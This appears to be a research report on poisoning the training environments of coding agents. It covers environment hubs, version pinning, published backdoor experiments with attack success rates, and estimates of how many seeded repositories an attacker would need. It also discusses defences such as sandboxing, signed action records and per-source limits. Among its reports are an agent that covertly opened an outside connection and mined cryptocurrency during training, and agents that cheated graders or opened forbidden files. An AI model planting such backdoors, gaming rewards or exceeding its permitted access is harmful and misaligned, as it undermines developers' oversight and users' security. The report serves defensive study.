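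Training on the hub's environments has also become easier. In February, Prime Intellect began offering to run the training on its own machines, with environments that the customer names in a short settings file. The company's *Releasing Lab* (2026) reports more than 10,000 such runs during the test period, but doesn't separate runs on customers' own environments from runs on someone else's.

### What happens when someone uploads

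The hub automatically checks every upload, as Prime Intellect's *Environment Actions* explains. It builds the environment in a fresh container, installs the package, runs its tests and shows the result beside that version. Users can see from this whether the package works, but the uploader wrote the tests, so an environment with a slanted reward can pass as easily as one with a fair reward.

Prime Intellect's *Create & Upload Environment* and Harbor's *Publishing a dataset* explain how to publish. Neither guide includes a human review, an author's signature or a procedure for removing a harmful environment. The companies might well remove one if somebody reported it, but the guides give users no reason to assume that anyone has read the reward code.

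Prime Intellect's *Browse Environments*, available as a repost, also gives instructions to coding agents that help people choose environments. The agent should prefer the company's own environments, keep only candidates that passed their latest check, and favour those updated in roughly the last two months. It should also run a short trial, and can download the source code to inspect it.

Preferring the company's own account is a sensible precaution, since an outsider can't easily publish there. An outsider could meet the other conditions by keeping a working package up to date. The preference for recent updates may reduce safety, because people have had less time to examine a new version.

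Harbor's site features one collection that went through much heavier review, the Harbor Index. According to Harbor, its makers started with more than 6,000 candidate tasks and reduced them to 82 through repeated model runs, automatic searches for broken tasks, human audits and checks for reward hacking. The Index is a benchmark, though, and training needs far more tasks. Having people audit that many would be expensive.

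### From a GitHub project to a training run

Many shared environments are repackaged versions of older collections. In July 2026, Prime Intellect published a catalogue of about 365,000 tasks from 23 collections, which users can load through the same software. It has about 198,000 software engineering tasks, 137,600 web-search tasks and 28,600 terminal tasks, in which an agent works by typing commands. Some of the software engineering tasks come from SWE-rebench V2 and OpenSWE, two of the pipelines described earlier.

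The company keeps each collection's original grading method, which for SWE-rebench V2 includes about 3,600 lines of code for reading test output. Keeping the original code makes the results comparable with other people's, but it also preserves an author's influence on the reward after repackaging. Several parties handle a bug fix in SWE-rebench V2 before a model trains on it.

| Step | Who takes it | What they check | What they accept from others |
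| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging the fix and its tests | The project's maintainers | Whether they want the change | The contributor's account of the problem |
| Turning the fix into a task | Badertdinov and colleagues | Whether the tests separate old code from repaired code, and whether the issue is clear | The fix and the tests |
| Cleaning and re-uploading the collection | Prime Intellect | Whether the task gives the same results in its own containers | The fix, the tests and the code that reads their output |
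| Training a model | Anyone who loads the task | Usually whether the model improves | Everything above |

None of these people has to ask who wrote the tests or why. Each later step also makes the task seem somewhat more credible. A user may trust a cleaned collection from a well-known company more than a stranger's repository, even though the reward still depends on the stranger's tests.

The catalogue also comes with about 135,000 prebuilt images, the stored copies that containers start from. They save trainers from installing each project again. But someone who reads the grading code sees only part of what will run, because the project's files and the other software it needs are in the image. Reading an image's contents is much more work than reading the grading code.

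### What validation removes

Prime Intellect validated several collections before re-uploading them. It repeated the before-and-after check on each task, retried failures up to ten times to separate unreliable tasks from broken ones, and ran further passes on some collections.

| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks after | Dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 15% |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1% |
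| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 53% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80% |

The company dropped tasks that had broken images, tests that needed the network, expected outputs that had changed, or tests that passed before the agent did anything. The 80% for SWE-rebench V2 includes entire programming languages that the company dropped when their images didn't work, so it doesn't mean that four tasks in five had bad tests. The company keeps the dropped tasks available so that others can check its decisions.

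The five cleaned collections contain 34,554 tasks, a little over a sixth of the software engineering tasks in the catalogue. Prime Intellect is still extending the process to other collections.

A hostile task would normally survive validation, since its author writes both the patch and the tests it has to pass. Validation could also increase the task's influence by removing other tasks. An average repository supplies about nine tasks to SWE-rebench V2, or 0.03% of the full collection. If all nine survived, they would make up 0.14% of the cleaned collection, about five times the share.

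Even accidental defects can pass the checks. Zarov and colleagues found problems with empty descriptions in R2E-Gym, although 99% of that collection passed Prime Intellect's validation. The validation runs the tests and the patch, so a problem can pass without any instructions for the agent. They also found that SWE-rebench V2 revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and that 982 tasks in TMax-15K, a collection of terminal tasks, lacked programs they needed.

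Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training, but they describe training itself as the real test, because increasingly capable agents were then trying to maximise the reward. During training, they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Watching training is a good way to find leaks and broken tasks, because agents visibly exploit the leaks or get stuck on the broken tasks. It would be less likely to reveal a seeded task that agents solved in an ordinary-looking way.

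### Who trains on shared environments

INTELLECT-3 is the clearest example of a model trained on environments from the hub. It has 106 billion parameters and was built on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. When Prime Intellect launched the hub, it described many crowdsourced environments as contributing to INTELLECT-3. In October 2025, it announced that it was already training and evaluating the model on community contributions.

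The finished model's reinforcement learning used seven environments, all under Prime Intellect's own account. Two cover software engineering, and the others cover mathematics, programming problems, science, logic and web research. The hub had more than 500 environments by then, and Senghaas and colleagues describe their selection as a small slice of them.

None of these environments came from an outsider's account, but outsiders could still have written some of the code, because they could also contribute through Prime Intellect's own GitHub repository. Senghaas and colleagues write that they designed the mathematics environment and developed both software engineering environments themselves, and they call the others theirs too. Outsiders therefore probably wrote none or almost none of the environments.

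Outsiders had more influence on the data inside these environments. The mathematics problems came from four public collections, and the science and logic problems came from two others. The software engineering environments support tasks in the R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and Multi-SWE-bench formats, with more than 20,000 images containing GitHub projects. Those projects' test suites determined the reward. An outsider would have had a better chance of influencing this stage of INTELLECT-3's training through a GitHub repository than through an upload to the hub.

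Other people's uploads may have entered INTELLECT-3's training before reinforcement learning. Senghaas and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, produce 38,400 examples in "other environments" on the hub, then trained INTELLECT-3 to imitate them. These examples made up less than 1% of the text in the listed imitation data. The report doesn't name the environments or their authors. If an outsider wrote one, its instructions shaped some of the examples that INTELLECT-3 learned to imitate.

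Larger developers also use shared material. Alibaba's Qwen team made tasks for Qwen3-Coder-Next by planting bugs in the open collections SWE-smith, SWE-Flow, SWE-rebench and Multi-SWE-RL, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*. Multi-SWE-RL lost more than half its tasks in Prime Intellect's validation, though the Qwen team ran its own check on the tasks it made.

### Changes after a review

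Even after a reviewer has read every line of an environment and found nothing wrong, its author can upload a new version the next day. The automatic check runs again, but the human review doesn't. According to Prime Intellect's *Install & Use Environment*, users who don't specify a version get the latest one. The company's examples for hosted training also name an environment without a version number.

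Pinning, or requesting an exact version, solves much of this problem. The hub keeps old versions, and Prime Intellect's upload command rejects a version number that already exists. Someone who pins a reviewed version should therefore keep getting the same package.

The package may still depend on code in a separate Git repository, and that code can change. The installer uv restricts such dependencies for security reasons when they come through another package. Prime Intellect works around this by passing them to uv as if the user had requested them. Its example gives the repository's address but no version, so people who install the same environment a month apart could get different code.

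Container images raise a similar problem. In one of the company's examples for OpenEnv environments, the package identifies its image by the label "latest", so even a pinned package could start a different container if the author moves that label to a new image. An OpenEnv environment that runs as a service on its author's account could change without the trainer installing anything.

Harbor handles versions more strictly. When it opened its registry, Harbor (2026) gave every published task a digest, a long number computed from the task's files. Changing one character produces a different digest. A dataset lists its tasks by digest, so it keeps the versions its maker chose until someone deliberately updates them. But a digest doesn't cover software that the container recipe downloads later, and listing tasks by digest preserves malicious tasks too.

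Loading tasks by dataset name creates another risk. Hugging Face maintains a popular training library, TRL, which can load Harbor tasks from a Hugging Face dataset. In Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, users specify the dataset by its owner and name, and none of the listed settings lets them choose a particular revision. If the owner deleted the account and someone else could register the same name, an old training script might fetch the new owner's tasks without warning.

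The risk depends on each platform's rules for reusing names. Harbor creates an organisation for anyone who publishes under a name that doesn't exist yet, and its publishing guide doesn't cover whether a deleted organisation's name becomes available again. A trainer who had recorded only the name would probably miss the substitution, which a recorded digest would reveal.

### Reading the reward code

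Defenders can inspect environments on open hubs, unlike those sold privately. Anyone can download an environment's source from Prime Intellect's hub with one command and read how it computes the reward. The company also publishes its exclusions, and outside researchers can audit the same tasks that developers train on. Public access allowed Rajan to find wrong fixes in released training data, and Zarov and colleagues to find leaks in open collections.

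Public code also makes an attack riskier for the attacker. Anyone can see which account uploaded a suspicious reward function, and can examine the function for as long as the hub keeps the old version. When a vendor sells an environment to one developer, only the vendor and the buyer can inspect it, and the buyer may have little time to read thousands of graders.

This protection depends on somebody reading the code, and neither a download count nor a passed automatic check shows that anyone has. Problems are easiest to spot in a short reward function with an obvious oddity. They are much harder to spot when the reward comes from thousands of tests written by different people, as in the software engineering collections, because a reader has to understand each project well enough to recognise a requirement that the task didn't need.

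## Has anyone implanted a behaviour this way, and how much poison did it take?

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole attack, in which an outsider seeds a repository and a coding agent learns the behaviour the outsider intended by training on it. Researchers have tested parts of this attack separately. Yang and colleagues built hostile repositories but used them to attack agents already in use, without training a model. Guo and colleagues trained models on hostile tasks, but they put the tasks into the training set themselves, so their experiment doesn't show whether an outsider could have done so.

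### Hostile prompts and an honest grader

In Guo and colleagues' study, the attacker supplies some of the reinforcement learning tasks and controls nothing else, roughly like someone who uploads a collection of tasks that a developer then uses. The grader is an ordinary program that checks answers to maths, science or coding problems.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust to poisoned preference data because it uses no outside preference labels. However, the training tasks can still be poisoned. Guo and colleagues joined each ordinary problem to a harmful request and worded the prompt so that a model that refused the request also left the problem unsolved and earned no reward. The grader checked only the solution, so a correct one earned the full reward even when harmful material came with it.

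The team mixed 200 such prompts into about 8,000 maths problems, 13,000 science problems or 10,000 coding problems, and trained five models with GRPO. They measured harmful answers with the trigger present. These are the results for coding.

| Model | Harmful answers after clean training | Harmful answers after poisoned training | Coding score, clean | Coding score, poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
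| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 13.0% | 74.9% | 38.8 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 15.2% | 64.3% | 41.3 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 10.8% | 62.8% | 45.8 | 45.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 25.8% | 68.0% | 15.0 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 11.4% | 76.3% | 32.4 | 33.2 |

The backdoor worked in every model, and a developer who watched only the coding scores would not have noticed it. Safety without the trigger also hardly changed. The effect extended beyond the kind of request used in training. On two other tests, one of harmful agent tasks and one of malicious code, the attack succeeded 2.83 times as often as before.

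This is good evidence that a grader that scores correctly doesn't protect a developer from poisoned tasks, but much weaker evidence about coding agents. The model read a puzzle and wrote one answer, without exploring a repository or running commands. The implanted behaviour was answering harmful requests, which the models already did occasionally. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their attack needs long instructions, which are easier to detect than a short trigger, and that it has so far worked only for this type of behaviour. A GitHub issue that reported a bug and also asked for something harmful would look very odd, and a pipeline that rewrites its issues would probably drop the request.

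The 200 prompts were carefully chosen. The researchers first tried a larger pool on open models and kept the prompts that produced the most varied results. They also checked that the answers were both correct and harmful. Without that check, success on one benchmark fell from 59.0% to 9.3%. An attacker who couldn't choose prompts so carefully would presumably need more than 200.

### Environments that never touch the reward

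*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that replacing the grader in a stranger's environment may not be enough to protect a developer, at least for small agents that learn to play video games or steer robots. The attacker releases a simulator, the program that computes what happens after each of the agent's actions. The developer calculates the rewards separately, and the attacker can neither see nor change them.

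Now and then the simulator shows the agent a trigger. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulation continues normally. Otherwise, the simulator replaces the agent's choices with random actions for a while, which usually earns a poor score. The agent therefore learns to take the attacker's action when it sees the trigger, even though none of the rewards are falsified. Rathbun and colleagues prove that this works whenever random behaviour is a bad strategy, which is true of nearly any task worth training on. They tested it on Atari games and simulated robots, where it did at least as well as older attacks that could edit the rewards. It also carried over to a small wheeled robot, which drove into another vehicle at a crossing when it saw the trigger.

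Developers sometimes train a game-playing agent against an opponent that somebody else built. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker controls only that opponent, which makes only legal moves. When the agent answers a certain sequence of moves in the way the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose. *Fox in the Henhouse* tested this attack on Pong, Surround and Boxing. With 3% of the training experience corrupted this way, the trained agents performed over 90% of the triggered actions, and their average score fell by 80%.

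An outsider could carry out either attack, since anyone can publish a simulator or an opponent. But neither attack involves a language model. The agents attacked start with no habits and choose from a short list of moves, while a coding agent starts with firm habits and writes commands of any length. A container that ignored the agent's commands would also fail in ways that a developer might notice. The attacks still matter for environment hubs, because a shared environment can teach a behaviour through what it shows the agent after each step, as well as through its reward code.

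### Pages and documents that anyone could publish

Some attackers in these studies only write text. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and tool outputs that a teacher model read while recording demonstrations, but did not alter the recordings directly. On web tasks, the poisoned demonstrations also had to pass two rounds of checks by other models before a student model learned from them.

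| | Tool-use tasks | Web tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned demonstrations | 200 of about 4,000 | 1,242 of about 54,000 |
| Student obeyed the hidden instruction before training | 17% | 41% |
| Student obeyed it after training | 100% | 91.65% |

The "before" figures matter because the hidden instruction is also the trigger, and the students were already somewhat vulnerable to it. Training made them almost completely vulnerable. The tool-use student's success at its intended task also rose from 22.6% to 43.8%, so the poisoned data looked like good data.

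This attack works through imitation, and developers of coding agents also train on recordings of a model working in strangers' repositories, such as Chen and colleagues' 500,000 from SWE-Universe. A stranger's text could influence those recordings in the way Boisvert and colleagues describe. However, the researchers chose how many pages to poison, whereas a real attacker would have to wait for the teacher model to encounter the poisoned text.

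Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, moved the attack to pretraining, the earliest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from the web. Their attacker can only add documents to that text. The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned each one into an agent that types commands. The later training was all clean and consisted of imitation, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally GRPO on command-line tasks.

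When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts that contained the trigger. The rate for a single attempt would be lower. The trigger was ordinary text that the target's own computers would produce. With a rare string that the attacker would have to plant, the 32-attempt rate was 10.5%. Agents trained without poison never ran the command.

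Clean reinforcement learning did almost nothing to remove the more effective backdoor, which stood at 92.0% before the last two stages. This makes sense, because the clean tasks didn't contain the trigger, so the behaviour never appeared and couldn't be punished. Poisoned documents that stated the attacker's rule as a plain fact worked far better than fake transcripts of an agent obeying it, which reached 3.2%.

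This attacker needs only the ability to put documents on the web, which is the most ordinary ability of any attacker here. The number of documents is less ordinary, since 0.1% came to about 500,000 by the paper's own proportions. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command, and they leave open whether the method could teach an agent to write subtly flawed code suited to each project.

### Clean rewards that strengthen an earlier backdoor

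*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* studies a model trained first by imitation and then with rewards. The attacker adds a few examples to the imitation data. In these examples, the model sends the user's question to the attacker's server and uses the reply. After imitation training, the model contacts the server in 0 to 0.2% of responses, too rarely for anyone to notice.

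Then the developer runs ordinary GRPO on clean tasks, with a reward that hasn't been tampered with. The server returns correct answers, so the few attempts that use it score better, and training makes them more common. In one run with the open model Qwen3-8B, the rate of server use was zero for the first 144 steps and close to 100% by step 300, so an early check would have found nothing wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, reached about 98%. On questions unlike those in training, the two models' rates were much lower, at about 20% and 13%.

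The attacker can also attach extra material to the correct answers. In one version, the server added a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer. Qwen3-8B copied it into its replies, training rewarded those replies, and the model began to recommend the brand on its own. Mentions rose from 7% to 68% on 103 questions the model hadn't seen. The researchers repeated this with insecure code and tested the models on 300 ordinary coding requests, counting only responses that didn't contact the server.

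| Model | Poisoned examples | Insecure code before reinforcement learning | Insecure code after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80 | 4% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 6% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 300 | 6% | 72% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30 billion parameters | 50 | 12% | 22% |

This is probably the most worrying result for coding agents. It is the only one of these experiments that changed how a model writes everyday code. The insecure code earned no reward of its own, but it accompanied correct answers, and GRPO reinforces everything in a successful attempt.

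The attack needs both poisoned imitation data and a server that the model can reach throughout training, a combination the paper calls hard to obtain in practice. An outsider might poison the imitation data through a public dataset, but a developer who cuts off internet access during training would block the server. Reinforcement learning failed to amplify the behaviour in a version trained with less poison, so the attack needs some minimum amount. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to repeat the advertisement, and its response said the message seemed designed to make it promote a product. It might be less likely to refuse something that didn't look like an advertisement.

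### Full control of training

The highest success rate on realistic coding work comes from *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), where the attacker has control over training that no outsider has. The attacker takes an existing open model, trains it further with data and methods the attacker chooses, and publishes the result for others to download. The victims are the people who download the model, rather than a developer whose own training was compromised.

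The team started with about 2,400 solved coding tasks and added poisoned copies in which the agent encounters a trigger and runs a harmful command. They trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to imitate the mixture. This damaged the models' coding skill, so the team followed it with a short period of reinforcement learning. In the 4-billion-parameter model, this restored the skill without removing the backdoor. That model ran the attacker's command in up to 96.2% of trials on five real GitHub projects that it hadn't seen in training.

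Two details suggest that an outsider would find this harder. The poisoned examples included written-out reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger. Without that reasoning, success on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. Someone who only writes tests can't supply a model's reasoning, though the model might develop suitable reasoning of its own. The backdoor was also weaker when the models ran in software other than Claude Code, the coding tool used to create the examples. In OpenAI's Codex, average success fell from 97.0% to 37.3% for the smaller model and from 91.0% to 63.0% for the larger one.

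Three of the researchers also worked on *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft article that appeared in the same month. It discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned downloadable models as ways to make coding agents run an attacker's commands. An outsider could publish a poisoned dataset, but a developer would still have to choose to use it.

### A fixed number or a fixed share?

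Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that poisoning a large model takes roughly the same number of documents as poisoning a small one. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text. Researchers had previously measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were fairly safe, because even a small percentage of an enormous dataset is more than most attackers could write.

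The same team found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Guo and colleagues report that in reinforcement learning, too, the attack success rate stayed about the same as the clean dataset grew and the number of poisoned prompts held constant. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a 61.7% attack success rate when trained on only the 200 poisoned coding prompts, slightly less than with 10,000 clean problems mixed in.

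GRPO plausibly explains this, because it compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task. Clean tasks therefore don't undo what the model learns from a poisoned one unless they happen to penalise the same behaviour, and a dataset could grow a great deal without containing any that do.

Later results look less favourable to the attacker.

| Experiment | Poison | Compared with the clean data | Success with the trigger |
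| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 250 documents | 0.00016% in the largest models | Reliable |
| Hu and colleagues, running a command | 2,500 documents | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, same trigger | About 500,000 documents | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, leaking data through a tool | 40 demonstrations | 1% | 0% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, same behaviour | 100 demonstrations | 2.5% | 97.1% |
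| Syros and colleagues, running a command in unfamiliar projects | About 240 examples | 10% | 0% |
| Syros and colleagues, same task | About 1,200 examples | 50% | 84.1 to 94.8% |

Hu and colleagues again count a success if any of 32 attempts works, and the 1.4% comes from a single training run. Even so, ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed produced only a faint effect, and Syros and colleagues found that about 240 complete examples had no effect outside the training distribution.

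The newer experiments count against the claim that a small amount of poison is enough to implant complicated behaviours. They don't test a separate claim, often confused with that one, that the amount needed doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. Both teams kept the clean data fixed and changed only the poison, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data went up together.

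The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour. Gibberish is easy to learn because the model only has to do one thing badly, while an agent that runs a particular command has to recognise the trigger in the middle of long and varied work. There can also be a sharp threshold, so an attacker who fell slightly short could fail completely. Boisvert and colleagues got 1.0% success with 80 demonstrations and 97.1% with 100. On web tasks, they found no success below 225 demonstrations.

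It is unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. Hu and colleagues' success rate rose from 13.1% to 92.7% between their smallest and largest models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 9 poisoned examples while Qwen3-8B needed 30. But Guo and colleagues had slightly less success with their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model than with the 3-billion-parameter one, and Syros and colleagues saw no consistent difference. The leading coding agents are far larger than nearly all of these models and go through much more reinforcement learning.

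Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened one of their backdoors. Reinforcement learning usually comes last, so less clean training follows to weaken a behaviour learned at that stage.

### How many repositories would that take?

Nobody has measured how many slanted tests it takes to implant a behaviour in a coding agent. The closest available figure comes from Guo and colleagues, who used 200 prompts, or about 2% of their data. For the three collections of scraped tasks, a fixed count of 200 and a 2% share give very different estimates.

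| Collection | Average tasks per repository | Repositories needed for 200 tasks | Repositories needed for 2% of the tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Universe | 15.3 | 13 | 1,059 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 8.9 | 23 | 72 |
| OpenSWE | 3.5 | 56 | 256 |

Poisoning thirteen repositories would be a small project for a determined attacker, while poisoning 1,059 would be a large operation. The biggest collection is the easiest to poison if an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned tasks, because its repositories supply the most tasks each, but the hardest if the attack needs a fixed share of all tasks.

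But the table assumes that the developer trains on every task. If a developer instead picked 10,000 tasks at random from SWE-Universe's 807,693, and an outsider had seeded 200 of the full set, only two or three seeded tasks would turn up in training. To get 200 into the run, the outsider would have to seed about 16,000 tasks, which takes 1,059 repositories. That is the same number of repositories as for a 2% share, because 200 is 2% of 10,000. For a run of 24,667 tasks, the number DeepSeek lists for its coding agent, the outsider would need about 430 repositories.

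With random selection, an outsider who needs a fixed number of poisoned tasks in the training run must therefore poison a certain share of the collection, so the dispute over number versus share matters less to them than it first seems. The size of the training run relative to the collection matters more, and small, carefully cleaned collections are the most exposed on this count. Prime Intellect's version of SWE-rebench V2 has only 6,275 tasks, so a developer could easily train on all of it, and 2% would be about 126 tasks, or 14 average repositories.

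Developers usually don't select tasks at random, which could help or hurt the attacker. A developer might drop the tasks that the model always or never solves, which were about half of all tasks early in the R2E-Gym training described above. If all the seeded tasks survived that filter, their share would roughly double. If the attacker misjudged the difficulty, so that the model always or never solved the seeded tasks, their share would fall to zero.

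Earlier filters add to the work. SWE-rebench V2 turned about one candidate in 18 into a finished task, so at that rate an owner would need some 3,600 pull requests to get 200 tasks. A careful owner would do better than average, but would still need a long series of believable bugs with matching fixes.

Guo and colleagues went through their data five times with eight attempts per prompt, so the 200 prompts produced 8,000 attempts. A developer with a very large collection might also use each task only once. If the effect depends on how often the behaviour comes up in training, the attacker would then need 1,000 tasks in the run instead of 200. Souly and colleagues suspect something similar in pretraining, where poison concentrated in fewer training steps worked less well.

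All these estimates apply a number from one behaviour to another. Guo and colleagues' prompts all pushed hard in the same direction, against the single habit of refusal. Implanting a slight preference in how to write a log message might take fewer tasks, or many more if the model treated the preference as each project's local convention.

### Attacks and accidents outside the laboratory

Attackers do tamper with public code, including code for AI agents. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building agents contained a program that stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud services and for GitHub's automated checks. "Poisoned" in that headline means that the package was malicious, not that a model was trained on poisoned data.

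*AI Security Incident Case*, from the security company NSFOCUS, gives a similar account of another attack, by Miasma, a self-spreading program that infected 32 packages published under a Red Hat name in June 2026 before it reached Microsoft's repositories on GitHub. Everyday AI coding tools, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, carried out one step of that attack.

These accounts describe attacks on software and its users, not attempts to change what a model learns. They are relevant mainly because of the access the attackers gained. The attackers behind Miasma used hijacked publishing credentials to release packages with genuine integrity signatures, so criminals can evidently already get the kind of access a stolen maintainer's account provides.

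Training has also produced unwanted behaviour in real systems without any attacker. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* recounts two cases in which a company had full access to its own training but learned of the problem from another source. During reinforcement learning, Alibaba's ROME agent opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Monitoring of the training run missed this, and only alerts from a cloud firewall revealed it. At OpenAI, a reward gave a released model an odd habit involving goblins, and the cause went unnoticed until a leaked system prompt drew public attention to it.

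That makes the lack of a well-known poisoning case hard to interpret. Banerjee points out that the most successful sabotage goes unreported, since victims don't like to admit it and attackers have no reason to advertise it. A seeded task would be especially easy to miss, because its effect might be a mild preference that looks like any other quirk of training. On the other hand, attackers have easier options. They can use or sell stolen credentials the same day, while a seeded repository might take a year to affect a model, if it ever does.

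## Which defences would stop a hostile author rather than a cheating agent?

Most of the safeguards that developers describe assume that the task is honest and the model may cheat. They hide the answer from the model, block its access to the tests and look for signs that it avoided the work. In seeding, the task is dishonest and the model does not cheat. In the backup program whose tests accept only labelled fields, for example, the model repairs the crash without breaking any rule, but the author's test rewards only some of the good repairs. A safeguard could prevent all cheating and still leave that test unchanged.

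Some of these safeguards still get in a hostile author's way, though mostly by accident.

### Hiding the answer and protecting the tests

In *One to More, More to One*, an Alibaba team describes software that cleans up a project's history before each attempt. It returns the project to the old version of the code, deletes the branches and labels that lead to later work, and erases the leftover data from which Git could restore them. If the clean-up fails, the attempt doesn't count. In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi also removes build logs, compiled files and caches, which can contain the fix if someone built the project after applying it.

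The clean-up doesn't change the author's tests, but it does remove the author's gold patch, so an agent can't copy it.

Blocking the network completely would also stop a model from contacting an attacker's own server, which is how the attack in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* worked. Xiaomi cuts its containers off from upstream fixes and later package versions. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* calls a complete block unreasonable because agents need to install packages and read documentation. Qwen's narrower rule against downloading from repositories would probably not prevent contact with an attacker's server. Neither measure affects the backup program's log test, which doesn't use the network.

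Prime Intellect withholds test files, expected outputs and grading scripts until the agent has finished. Some of the original collections left them readable inside the container. The company calls this "mitigation, not a guarantee" as long as the agent and the grader share a container. Withholding the tests could even slightly help a hostile author. If the model could read the log test, nearly all its attempts would use labelled fields and pass, so training would have little to reinforce.

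Grading outside the container where the agent worked helps more. The Alibaba team extracts the agent's changes to the source code, applies them to a fresh copy of the original project, then adds and runs the hidden tests. The Qwen team also grades in a dedicated container. A hostile test then has access only to the submitted code, but it can still reward anything in that code, including the format of a log message.

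### Searching for exploits before training

Xiaomi uses an agent to search for exploits, which are ways to earn rewards without doing the work. The company gave it examples from early experiments, such as recovering a fix from a cache or from a preinstalled copy of the project. The agent checked each environment for these exploits and looked for new ones. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, it found many that the company had not seen during training and that its clean-up had missed. Xiaomi repaired the environments and reran the agent until it found no exploits in any of them.

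Audits continued during training, and a grading model set the reward to zero for attempts it confirmed as cheating. Confirmed cases were always fewer than 2% of attempts.

This is good evidence that a determined search finds leaks that ordinary cleaning misses. But the agent looks for ways to earn rewards without a proper repair, and the log test's fault is that it may not reward a proper repair. An agent searching for exploits could therefore report, correctly, that it had found none. It would be more useful here to have an agent try to write correct repairs that fail the test. Liu and colleagues did roughly this when they tested alternative patches on 17,861 tasks, though they were looking for careless tests.

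### A signed record of the agent's actions

*Signed RL Environments* addresses cheating that tests on finished code can't detect, such as claiming to have run a check that was never run, or opening a forbidden file without leaving a trace in the result. In a signed environment, the agent can act only through channels that record what it does. A separate program that the agent can't reach cryptographically signs each command and network request before it takes effect, and each opening of a forbidden file when the operating system reports it. Editing the record later breaks the signature. A grader without network access computes the reward from the record and the final state of the task, so anyone with the record can recompute it.

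In one of the released tasks, the agent has to replace a leaked access key without opening a file that contains other services' secrets. Three Claude models opened that file in 11 of 24 attempts, usually while searching the whole project for leftover copies of the old key. A grader that checked only the final state would not have detected this. When the instructions repeated the rule against opening the file at that step and explained that it also applied to searches, the models opened the file in 0 of 24 attempts.

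Before use, each grader must also pass a "release gate" by giving full reward to two honest solutions and none to a set of scripted cheats. The release includes 40 of these cheats. They exposed holes in the graders: one cheat, which wrote a secret backwards in a file, earned full marks at first. According to the paper, a model trained against these graders might find other holes. Each of the paper's single-model results is based on only eight attempts per version of the task.

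The signature guarantees the record of what the agent did, but the task's author still writes the scoring program. If that program rewarded the agent for using labelled fields, the record would prove that the agent had used them and that the reward followed the author's rule. Like the packages on Prime Intellect's hub, signed environments can also base the reward on how the agent worked, which gives a hostile author more options than scoring only the finished code.

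The release gate could be adapted fairly easily to stop hostile authors. The paper requires the two honest solutions to use different methods, so that the grader doesn't accept only one way of doing the job. If someone other than the author wrote those solutions from the instructions alone, a grader that checks for something the instructions don't mention would probably reject at least one of them. Nobody appears to have tested this on a hostile grader.

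### Limiting how much one source can supply

A developer could instead limit how many tasks come from any one repository, owner or contributor. This proposal is untested as a defence against seeding, although some developers may already limit sources for other reasons, such as variety.

The limit on each source should be a number of tasks rather than a percentage. Guo and colleagues needed about 200 poisoned prompts whether or not they added thousands of clean ones. In SWE-Universe, even a limit of 0.1% would allow a single source more than 800 tasks.

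A low limit also discards a lot of honest material, as a calculation from the average sizes of two collections shows.

| Most tasks allowed per repository | Repositories needed to supply 200 tasks | Most of SWE-rebench V2 that could remain | Most of SWE-Universe that could remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20 | 100% | 66% |
| 5 | 40 | 56% | 33% |
| 1 | 200 | 11% | 7% |

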